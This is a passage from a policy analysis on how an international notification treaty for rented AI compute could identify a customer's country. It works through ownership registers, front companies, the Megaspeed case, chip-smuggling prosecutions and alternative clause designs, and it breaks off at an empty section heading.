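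Malaysia could look up J itself but would need Singapore's help to look up O. A treaty could require the state of registration to answer such a request within a few days. Even then, the two registers might differ on who counts as a beneficial owner, because Malaysia uses a 20% threshold while many other countries use 25%.

A public register can still be inaccurate. The campaign group Global Witness found in 2018 that Britain's register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two. Since November 2025, Britain has been phasing in identity checks for the people on it. The checks should remove invented people, but they can't show that a real person is the true owner, so F's nominee could pass with a genuine passport.

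A 2018 EU directive required member states to let the public see who owned companies. A company owner in Luxembourg argued that publication put him and his family at risk of kidnapping and blackmail. On 22 November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the requirement because it interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and other countries soon closed their registers to the public.

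A 2024 directive opens the registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering. It also gives the bodies that run the registers stronger powers to check entries, including by inspecting companies. But access is tied to money laundering and related crimes, and a Malaysian official checking a compute customer has a different purpose, so the treaty would need its own legal basis for such requests. The treaty could reduce the privacy problem by requiring the notice to give only the owner's country and leaving the name with the host state.

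The United States has largely abandoned its register of beneficial owners, which Congress created in 2021 and the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, runs. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), issued in March, exempted companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, but not American ones. The Treasury made the change permanent in August 2026. Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons* (2026) puts the number of companies still covered at about 28,000, compared with the 32 million originally expected.

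H could therefore form a company in Delaware to rent compute in Malaysia. That company would be American and would not have to report the founder to FinCEN, even though the founder is a foreigner. An American bank might still know who owns the company, because financial institutions still have a separate duty to identify their customers' owners, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) points out. But Malaysia would have to ask Washington to get that information from the bank, and H could use a bank outside the United States instead.

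FinCEN also plans to delete what US persons have already reported. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives a US passport or driver's licence as examples of how FinCEN will identify US persons. A driver's licence doesn't prove citizenship, since a Chinese citizen living in California can get one. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting records.

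In a worldwide review in April 2022, FATF reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on beneficial ownership, but only 9% were effective in practice. Those assessments predate the tougher version of Recommendation 24, so the figures may have improved, although the American register has since weakened. For now, Malaysia should check a foreign register entry against O's contracts, payments and login records. If the entry named somebody other than the founder, Malaysia would have reason to investigate before sending the notice to that person's country.

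## Front companies and hidden customers

F is registered in Indonesia, and a local nominee holds its shares. H pays for F's compute and uses it, but F has no need to show anyone a document that mentions H. An official might hope to expose F by applying several nationality tests, since each one looks at something different. But F or its nominee supplies the facts for all of them:

| Test | What the official reads | Result for F |
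|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | F's entry in the company register | Indonesia |
| Headquarters | the office address and managers that F declares | Indonesia |
| Ultimate parent | F's list of shareholders | no parent company |
| Ownership | the same list | 100% Indonesian |
| Control | the agreements F chooses to hand over | Indonesia |
| Beneficial owner | the nominee's declaration and passport | Indonesia |

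Combining tests works best when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a disguised customer and they failed independently, a customer would get past all of them only once in 64 attempts. But if an official believes the single story that a businessman in Jakarta owns and runs F, every test will give the wrong answer about H. A seventh test based on the same documents would hardly change the odds.

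Firms that set up companies for clients often have the first chance to question a client's story. In December 2009, Thai officials found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand company called SP Trading had leased the plane, but the company's register entry named only a nominee director in Auckland, not whoever had ordered the flight. GT Group, a firm that sold ready-made companies, had set up SP Trading. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman ask whether GT Group was typical.

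### Asking 3,700 firms for an anonymous company

The three political scientists tested this by posing as clients. In the working-paper version of *Global Shell Games*, they report sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. International standards require such firms to find out who their clients are. In the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), Sharman says the team wrote as 21 invented people. Some seemed harmless, while others had profiles suggesting corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the versions of the email at random so they could compare how firms treated different clients.

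Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Reminding firms of the international rules did not make them more careful. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

A client who wants secrecy doesn't need most firms to be careless. If 22% of replies ask for no documents, a client who gets ten replies has about a 92% chance that at least one firm will ask for nothing:

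$$1-(1-0.22)^{10}\approx 0.92$$

This assumes the firms' replies are independent. The same would apply to data centres under a treaty. If nine operators question F and the tenth doesn't, F will rent from the tenth.

In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, followed the rules less often than firms in developing countries. A host state therefore shouldn't trust a company's papers more because they come from Delaware or London.

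These experiments measured replies to emails, and a firm that asked for no identification at first might have wanted a passport before completing the sale. The original emails were sent in 2011 and 2012, before many countries tightened their laws, but the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) combine the more than 12,000 emails from both rounds with data on financial regulation to study whether rule changes made untraceable companies harder to get.

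Compute operators have more opportunity to ask questions than firms that sell companies by email, because renting out thousands of chips involves negotiations, engineers and large payments. But they also have more money to lose by asking. The effect of extra payment in the experiment suggests that operators may ask fewer questions of customers such as F, which could offer to pay above the market price.

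### Megaspeed's owners and its customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the most important recent case because it concerns rented compute as well as chips. Investigators want to know whether it sent chips to China and whether it is really a Chinese company. No authority has publicly established either claim.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and changed its name in March 2023. That November, a new Singapore company called Swiftdata became its sole owner. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found that the two companies have the same sole director. When she visited Swiftdata's registered address, an interior design firm had been there for more than four years, and its co-founder said he had never heard of Swiftdata.

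The empty address doesn't prove that someone else owns Megaspeed, since a holding company with no staff hardly needs an office. The register entry is little help in identifying the owner, because it leads from one Singapore company to another with the same director. In recent years, Megaspeed's auditors gave its accounts the most favourable opinion, but auditors check whether the accounts give a fair picture of a company's finances. A company can pass that check even if a treaty official would want to know more about its owners.

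The US Commerce Department noticed Megaspeed by monitoring where chips went. According to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026), it opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, American and Singaporean officials also inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

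Megaspeed's nationality would matter even if every chip stayed in South-East Asia. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that US officials are looking into whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration. If its headquarters or ultimate parent were in China, suppliers would have needed a licence to send it advanced chips anywhere in the world. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Specialists who had studied the ownership could not be more definite than that, and a Malaysian official who had to send a notice would probably have less time to study it.

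AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies one of Megaspeed's customers as Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. An unnamed source told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent compute in South-East Asia and received a claim on some of their assets as security. The source said such arrangements are common in the industry.

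Apex resembles O more than F, because it is a foreign subsidiary with a known Chinese parent. Notice of its rental would go to Singapore under the incorporation test and to China under the ultimate-parent test. Before November 2026, BIS's published advice still treated remote access as outside its export rules, so Alibaba had less reason to hide behind a front. Now that large rentals of this kind can require a licence, some customers will have a stronger reason to look like F.

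A security interest like Apex's could help an official identify a hidden customer. Malaysian company filings record Apex's claim on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there. A customer that pays billions in advance wants to be able to recover its money, and may have to put its own name, or a related company's, on a public record to do so. A host state should therefore check who has a claim on the provider's assets as well as who owns them. A claim doesn't necessarily give its holder control, but it can show who is paying for the compute.

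On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to its Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Alibaba says Apex never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

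The case became a public scandal because of Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), who admitted to an affair on 8 November. Reports had said that US authorities suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The affair may explain why so many reporters visited Megaspeed's offices that month, but it doesn't establish who owns the company or who used its chips.

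Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes BIS's November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The timing is consistent with this, but Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and others since February 2025 for possible false declarations about server purchases. In November, it said it had received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Both governments wanted to know what had happened to the chips, but they had trouble sharing evidence. Malaysia could expect at least as much difficulty if it asked Beijing who was behind F.

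### Prosecutions over smuggled chips

The other recent cases concern shipped hardware rather than remote use, but they are useful because the accused allegedly lied about who would receive the chips, and a hidden compute customer has to tell a similar lie. The Justice Department counted seventeen people charged in six investigations between the start of the current administration and November 2026. Most details below are allegations.

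In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two Americans and two Chinese citizens with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). Prosecutors said the group bought chips through a Tampa company that had "Realtor" in its name but had never handled a property sale. If so, the company was genuinely registered but misrepresented its business.

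A month later, prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that officials had seized more than $50 million in chips and detained two men. According to a summary on Webull, prosecutors accuse one of the men and his associates of using straw buyers and falsely claiming that the chips were for customers in the United States or other permitted countries. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner had already pleaded guilty in the same operation.

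Prosecutors said in both cases that money had come from China, about $3.9 million in the Florida case and more than $50 million to Hao Global. A front company can give its supplier a false customer name, but the source of the payment may still point to the real customer.

In 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting chips with the help of brokers and a South-East Asian firm they called "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the firm was based in Bangkok and Alibaba was one of several final customers. According to Bloomberg, the court papers did not name Company-1, so the link to Alibaba has weaker support than the charges.

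Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the servers. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the servers went to Malaysia and that the home affairs minister did not yet know whether they had stayed there. Singapore could bring the case without proving that the servers reached China, because the alleged crime was lying to the suppliers. A notification treaty could likewise require host states to punish false answers about a customer. Prosecutors would have to prove that F's nominee lied about owning it, but they wouldn't need to determine whether H is Chinese or Singaporean.

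| Case | Remote use or hardware | Fact in dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | both | owner, headquarters and where chips went | under investigation |
| Florida | hardware | the buyer's business and the end user | charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | hardware | the end customer | guilty pleas and charges |
| Super Micro | hardware | the end customer | charges |
| Singapore servers | hardware | the end user named to suppliers | charges |

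An inspector can look for signs of smuggling by comparing a company's chip imports with the chips in its data centres. Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed's known sites seemed to hold far fewer chips than it had bought. This comparison would not reveal remote use. If H uses chips in Malaysia through F, every chip will be in its rack, and the inspector would have to ask the operator who was using them.

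### The warning signs of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated 13 May, lists eleven red flags for suppliers of AI chips. It also recommends checks on new customers, such as whether a company was founded after October 2022, when the United States first restricted these chips. BIS wrote the guidance for exporters, but a host state could use much of it:

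| Warning sign | What a host state could check |
|---|---|
| The customer was founded after October 2022 | the company register |
| It bought no advanced chips before then, or far more since | its own customs records, but not purchases elsewhere |
| It has little or no presence online | a web search |
| Its address is a home, a law office or a virtual office | a visit |
| It shares an address with a restricted company | published lists |
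| Nobody can establish where its headquarters or ultimate parent is | whether the answer is missing, but often not the true answer |
| The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | permits and a site visit |
| A cloud provider can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China | the provider's customer records |

Malaysia could most easily check the sign about power and cooling, because it approves large electricity connections. That sign helps find data centres that order chips and never install them, but it doesn't show who rents installed chips.

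The October 2022 date is becoming less useful. A check on founding dates would flag the French AI company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, both founded in 2023. It would miss Megaspeed, which has existed since 2015, but would flag its parent, Swiftdata. An official should look for recent changes of name, owner and business as well as a recent founding date. Megaspeed's total assets grew from about $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, which would have justified questions about a company of any age.

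Visiting a company's address is cheap and can reveal a lot. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026), an AFP report, describes the office of Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary as two desks in a shared workspace in Bangkok. But many real start-ups work from shared workspaces, and a front with enough money can rent a proper office and hire a receptionist.

None of these signs is strong enough to determine a customer's nationality. Suppose a host state has 1,000 large compute customers and 20 are fronts. Suppose also that a virtual office appears in 80% of the fronts and 30% of the honest companies. A check would flag 16 fronts and 294 honest customers, so only about 5% of the flagged companies would be fronts. If a second, unrelated sign were equally common and the official required both, the share would rise to about 13%. (These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published real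 ones for compute customers.)

A flag therefore justifies asking for bank records or an explanation, but it would be weak grounds for telling Beijing that an Indonesian customer is Chinese.

The sign about cloud users matters most for a notification treaty because it concerns the people who run work on the chips. Suppose F rents from a cloud provider that rents space in a Malaysian data centre. The data centre's owner may know only the provider's name. The guidance treats it as a warning sign if a provider cannot affirm where its users are headquartered, even if the provider itself is respectable. It also recommends that customers pass the export requirements on to their own customers, so that they still apply when someone resells the compute.

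But an affirmation is only as reliable as the provider's information. If the provider asked F, received the nominee's passport and believed it, the provider could honestly affirm that F was not headquartered in China.

### What a provider is supposed to know

Much of US export law, including the November 2026 rule, depends on whether a provider has "knowledge", which does not require certainty. The guidance warns companies not to "self-blind", which means avoiding information so that they can later deny having it.

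Under BIS's older advice, exporters don't have to check what a customer tells them unless there are red flags or the rules specifically require it. On its own, this would give providers a reason to ask as little as possible. The May 2025 guidance weakens that incentive by making an unknown headquarters a red flag in itself. The November 2026 rule goes further and requires due diligence on customers.

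Four Malaysian operators who rent chips to F might therefore stand as follows under the US rules:

| What the operator did | Does it have "knowledge" about H? |
|---|---|
| Checked F's papers and found nothing suspicious | probably not |
| Never asked where F was run from | perhaps, especially if there were other signs |
| Asked, got no answer and rented the chips anyway | easier to argue |
| Saw H paying the bills and ignored it | very likely |

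The second operator's case is difficult because not asking doesn't by itself prove that it avoided the truth. A small company may just have had a poor sales form. A prosecutor would look for emails in which a manager told staff not to ask, or for warning signs that any sensible operator would have followed up. Failing to do the required checks could be a separate offence, but it wouldn't show that the operator knew about H.

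BIS applies a similar idea to fronts for companies on its restricted lists. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports BIS's advice that a ban on taking part in violations applies if an exporter has any reason to know that another company is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one, regardless of who its registered shareholders are. BIS also treats overlapping board members and large minority stakes as reasons to look further. This approach can cover F without a percentage test, but only if someone has noticed the connection to H.

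A knowledge standard makes sense for punishment, since it would be harsh to fine an operator deceived by a skilled liar, but it works badly as the trigger for a notice. If operators had to report only the customers they knew to be Chinese, an operator that checked F's papers would report nothing about H, and one that never asked would claim to have nothing to report. A notice doesn't accuse the operator of anything, so the treaty could require one whether or not the operator knew about H. It could make the operator ask a fixed set of questions and report the answers, along with any questions the customer refused to answer. The operator would then be liable if it failed to ask, and F would be liable if it lied.

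Host states may also prefer not to know who a customer really is. Malaysia earns money from data centres, and a careful investigation could drive a large customer to Thailand. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. A notification treaty would probably have no comparable threat, so its members would need a way to find out whether a host state was checking, such as being allowed to ask how it verified a particular customer.

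### How F might come to light

Suppose F rents 2,000 chips for six months. Its file contains a certificate from the Indonesian register, the nominee's passport, an address in Jakarta and a statement that F has no parent company. Under any of the tests, Malaysia would send its notice to Indonesia.

The May 2025 signs might lead an official to look at F again. If F was founded in 2025 and has no website, no engineers and no earlier business, the official could fairly ask how it can afford 2,000 chips and what it wants them for. The nominee could answer that F has rich backers who value their privacy. An honest start-up might truthfully give the same answer, so the official would need evidence that F didn't write.

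Payments are the best place to start, because H pays for F. If the money comes straight from H's account, the operator's bank can show it. If it passes through other companies first, Malaysia may need help from banks in several countries, and the training run could finish before they reply. Logins may also point to Beijing, but an internet address shows at most where a connection came from, and F could have hired a contractor there. Payments and logins that both lead to H would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

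People may be a better source than any document. F's nominee, the clerk who prepares its accounts and the engineers who prepare its computing jobs may all know about H. Singapore's server investigation began with an anonymous tip. A treaty could protect people who report a hidden customer and let a nominee who comes forward early avoid a penalty. H would then have reason to worry that anyone it had asked to keep quiet might report it.

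Until such evidence appears, Malaysia shouldn't guess that F is Chinese. It could notify Indonesia that F is registered there and that nobody has verified who pays for the compute or uses it. Indonesia could then question the nominee, whom it can reach. If the answers identified H, Malaysia would correct the notice and send one to China, with the dates and size of the rental from the operator's records.

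## Combining the tests in a notification clause

An official in Malaysia has to be able to identify from the notification clause which government to write to. The table shows which country each test gives for O, J and F. The "declared" answers are based on public registers and the customer's own form. The "true" answers also use J's shareholders' agreement and the fact that F's nominee acts for H. O has declared everything, so its declared and true answers are the same.

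| Test | O | J, declared | J, true | F, declared | F, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Malaysia | Malaysia | Indonesia | Indonesia |
| Headquarters | China | Malaysia | Malaysia | Indonesia | China |
| Ownership | China | Malaysia and China | Malaysia and China | Indonesia | China |
| Control | China | Malaysia | Malaysia and China | Indonesia | China |
| Beneficial owner | Singapore | Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore | Indonesia | Singapore |

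(Headquarters means that of the ultimate parent, found by counting votes. Ownership uses a 25% threshold and treats H as Chinese because its managers work in Beijing. Beneficial owners belong to the country where they live, and J's local partner lives in Malaysia.)

### Three designs

This comparison of designs assumes the treaty is meant to show who can direct the chips. China should then be notified of all three rentals, because H uses F's chips, owns O and chooses J's chief executive. A notice is missed if China doesn't get it, and needless if it goes to any other foreign government. A rental has conflicting answers if the clause assigns it two or more countries, including Malaysia, without ranking them.

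| Design | Missed, declared / true | Needless, declared / true | Conflicting, declared / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every state that any test reaches | 1 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Fixed order, incorporation first | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Fixed order, control first | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Presume the parent's headquarters, allow rebuttal | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Notifying every state is the hardest design to evade. Only F evades it, and only until somebody discovers the nominee. But it would badly distort any count of compute by country. If O rents 500 chips, J 300 and F 2,000, the true total is 2,800. Once all the facts were known, the national totals would add up to 7,900, because O's chips would be counted in two countries and J's and F's in three each.

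The second design applies the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first answer. If incorporation came first, the other four tests would never be used, because every company is registered somewhere. Officials would probably like that order, since incorporation is the easiest test to apply. Starting with control works much better, but it still gives two countries for J once the official has read the shareholders' agreement, and the order of the tests can't settle a tie within a single test. Malaysia would also have to judge who controls every large customer, including the many ordinary ones.

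Under the third design, officials presume that a customer belongs to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, unless a state shows that someone else controls the customer. This design scores the same as the control-first order but takes far less work, because officials examine control only when a state raises it.

The weakness is that someone has to raise it. Malaysia would class J as Malaysian and, if the treaty covers only foreign customers, send no notice. China could learn about J from H, but it has little reason to ask for another 300 chips to be added to its total. The United States would have a reason to ask but wouldn't know about the rental.

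These scores depend on the treaty's purpose. If notices are meant to help governments supervise companies in their territory, Singapore should receive notice of O, but neither the control-first order nor the presumption would produce that notice.

### A clause that borrows from the first and third designs

A better clause would choose one country for the count but notify more than one government when the facts call for it:

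1. The customer's country is where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If it has no parent company, its own headquarters decides.
2. The host state notifies that country. It also sends a copy to any other country from which a company holds at least 25% of the customer or one of the listed rights over it, such as choosing the chief executive. The copy names the stake or right.
3. Only the country in paragraph 1 counts the compute in its total.
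4. Any party may show that somebody else controls the customer. Until the parties settle the matter, both countries receive notices.

With the declared facts, this clause misses only the notice about F and produces one unnecessary notice, to Indonesia. J counts as Malaysian, but China gets a copy of the notice because the share register shows H's 49% stake. With the true facts, the clause produces no errors or conflicts. It was written with these three customers in mind, though, so these results are limited evidence of how well it would work for others.

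The clause would still require a needless copy of a notice about a Malaysian start-up in which a passive Chinese investor holds 25%. It also leaves out H's founder unless a state invokes paragraph 4. If the clause covered people as well as companies, Singapore would get a copy of every notice about H's group just because the founder lives there.

### When the rule applies to both sides

The US phrase about headquarters and ultimate parents is only meant to identify companies from a list of countries. It covers a company run jointly from Beijing and Moscow, whichever office is the main one, because China and Russia are both on the list. A treaty would need a rule for choosing which of the two countries to notify, or a requirement to notify both.

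The phrase can also give a subsidiary two countries, its own and its parent's, which is why paragraph 1 looks at the parent first.

The United States can also change its own rule. BIS lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the five that need a licence for advanced chips, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use, from the licence duty for data centres serving Chinese companies. A treaty could reduce the number of notices with a similar exemption. But no party could extend the exemption or the list of countries alone, and somebody would have to check that a customer claiming the exemption wasn't training a general model.

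The easiest way to see whether the clause is fair is to apply it to American companies:

| Customer | Host state | Notice goes to | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a US company | Malaysia | United States | Singapore isn't told about a company on its register |
| Shanghai subsidiary of a US company | China | United States | China must report a rental between two companies on its soil |
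| Virginia subsidiary of H | United States | China | Washington must do the same for Beijing |
| US start-up, 25% owned by a Chinese company | Malaysia | United States, with a copy to China | Beijing learns what an American company rents |

The first case is easy because the American parent can tell its subsidiary what to run, and Washington can give orders to the parent. The second and third are harder because each government would have to report rentals that it probably regards as domestic. Since these two cases are symmetrical, the governments could agree to drop both by excluding subsidiaries that rent in the country where they are registered. But that compromise would create a serious loophole, because H could then avoid paragraph 1 in Malaysia by setting up a subsidiary there.

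The American start-up is the case most likely to end the negotiations. A 25% threshold seems modest to Washington when it covers H's stake in J, but under the same threshold Beijing would receive a copy of a notification about an American company with one large Chinese investor. The parties could raise the threshold to 50% and rely on the listed rights for smaller stakes. H's stake would still trigger a copy if Malaysia had read J's shareholders' agreement, but a passive stake below 50% wouldn't.

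A treaty between the United States and China would also need wording for companies run from Taiwan. US export rules can give Taiwan its own entry, but China would not sign a notice that called Taiwan the customer's country. The parties could write "economy" instead of "country", as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum does. Taiwan takes part in that forum as Chinese Taipei. The parties would still have to agree on who receives the notice.

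### What China objects to

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the November rule the day after its release. In a written answer to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. It said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, broke market rules and disrupted the chip supply chain. According to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the United States had "arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry asked for a return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

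The ministry did not dispute how BIS decides which companies are Chinese. This is only weak evidence that Beijing would accept the headquarters test, because a government that rejects a whole rule has no need to argue about its definitions.

Other Chinese statements better show what a treaty would have to avoid. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that in June, after an earlier U.S. move to close gaps in the chip rules, the Commerce Ministry had urged the United States to stop "discriminatory measures". In October, after Washington told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry again complained of discrimination but also asked the United States to make good use of the two countries'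 AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

A reciprocal treaty would address much of this. Malaysia would send notices because it had agreed to, so no American official would apply US law to a contract between a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer. American companies would face the same test, and the rental could go ahead.

But China would have good reason to worry about how a notice might be used. If Malaysia reports that O belongs to a group run from Beijing, and BIS sees the report, BIS could use it to demand a licence for the chips or to penalise the operator. The notice would then help enforce the rule China objects to. China would probably insist that nobody use notices for export control, and the United States would find it very hard to agree to ignore evidence it already had. This disagreement looks more serious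 than any over how to define a headquarters.

### What host states want

Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS released the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with it. His government also asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the official requirements once it had them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

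On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the importers' names. Such a list would show who owns the chips in Malaysia but not who rents them, so Malaysia would need a second set of records before it could send its first notice about O. A treaty that requires operators to identify their customers would give Malaysia those records, which may be one of the better reasons to join.

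However, Malaysia doesn't want to lose Chinese business. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition requiring US companies that make chips in Malaysia to export them only to the United States. But it would refuse conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing and making chips for their own markets, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He was talking about chip factories, but his distinction also depends on a company's nationality, and a Singapore company with a Chinese parent could fall on either side of it.

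Five days later, Anwar called the American restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now, and two ministers were to assess the impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)). A treaty that only required notices would suit Malaysia better than a ban, as long as other host states joined. If Thailand stayed out, customers who didn't want to be reported could rent there.

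The clause would affect Singapore both as a host of data centres and as the place where companies such as O are registered. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a government statement that Singapore does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws. That gives Singapore a reason to support a test based on O's parent rather than on O itself. Singapore would also want to know which companies on its register were renting large amounts of compute abroad, which it wouldn't learn from paragraph 1.

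### What draft AI agreements declare

Researchers have written a good deal about how states could verify an AI treaty, but much less about whose compute each state would declare. The most complete draft agreement is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft would ban large training runs under a coalition led by the United States and China.

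Each state would declare the chips on its territory, whoever owns or rents them. The duty would apply above the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 253,184 TPP. BIS's threshold for data centres, 12 million TPP, is about 47 times as high. Within 120 days, each state would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of these chips and how they are connected, but the register would have no entry for customers. Each state would update its entries at least every 90 days.

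Article II of the draft defines 20 terms, but not "customer" or "nationality". The omission appears deliberate, and it is reasonable because Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training wherever it happens, and the host state can inspect a data centre without knowing whether O is Singaporean or Chinese. Their notes consider a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. The draft makes each state responsible for the part that happens under its authority, so nobody has to decide the company's nationality.

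A notification treaty could copy this and require states to declare only their chips. It would be much easier to write, and F could not evade it by using a nominee. But other governments would learn only that Malaysia has 2,800 chips in use, and the notice is meant to tell them who is using those chips.

A customer's nationality also matters when the draft deals with states outside the agreement. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to such states, or to entities outside a member state, but customers there could still rent chips in a member state under supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes that members could ban these rentals too. If China and Malaysia had joined but Singapore had not, O would lose access under a registration test but keep it under a test based on its parent's headquarters. The ban would therefore have to define a customer's nationality,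 which the draft doesn't do.

The draft partly addresses Taiwan's case. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover data centres in Taiwan, but it wouldn't determine where Malaysia should send a notice about a Taiwanese customer.

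Studies of verification mostly concern the chips and what runs on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups its methods by whether they use the chips, equipment around them or people, and none of its main chapters is about customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys proposals for chip registries, a conditional safety treaty and an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. It finds them all at a conceptual or early stage, and the missing pieces it lists are technical, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. The proposals also lack a definition of the customer's country, which better chips won't provide.

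*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) comes closer because it proposes audits of how much compute a cloud provider supplies to each customer. The provider would work this out from its allocation and billing records:

$$\text{compute}=\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{active seconds}\times\text{number of chips}$$

An H200 can do about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second. If O runs 500 of them at 40% utilisation for 40 days, it performs about 6.8 × 10²³ operations. J's 300 chips perform about 4.1 × 10²³ at the same utilisation over the same period. If a treaty required a notice above 10²⁴ operations, neither customer would reach the threshold alone, but their combined total of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ would exceed it.

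Because a customer could spread its work over several providers, the study proposes that providers share information. As with BIS's threshold, somebody would still have to decide first that O and J belong together.

### Keeping a notice correct

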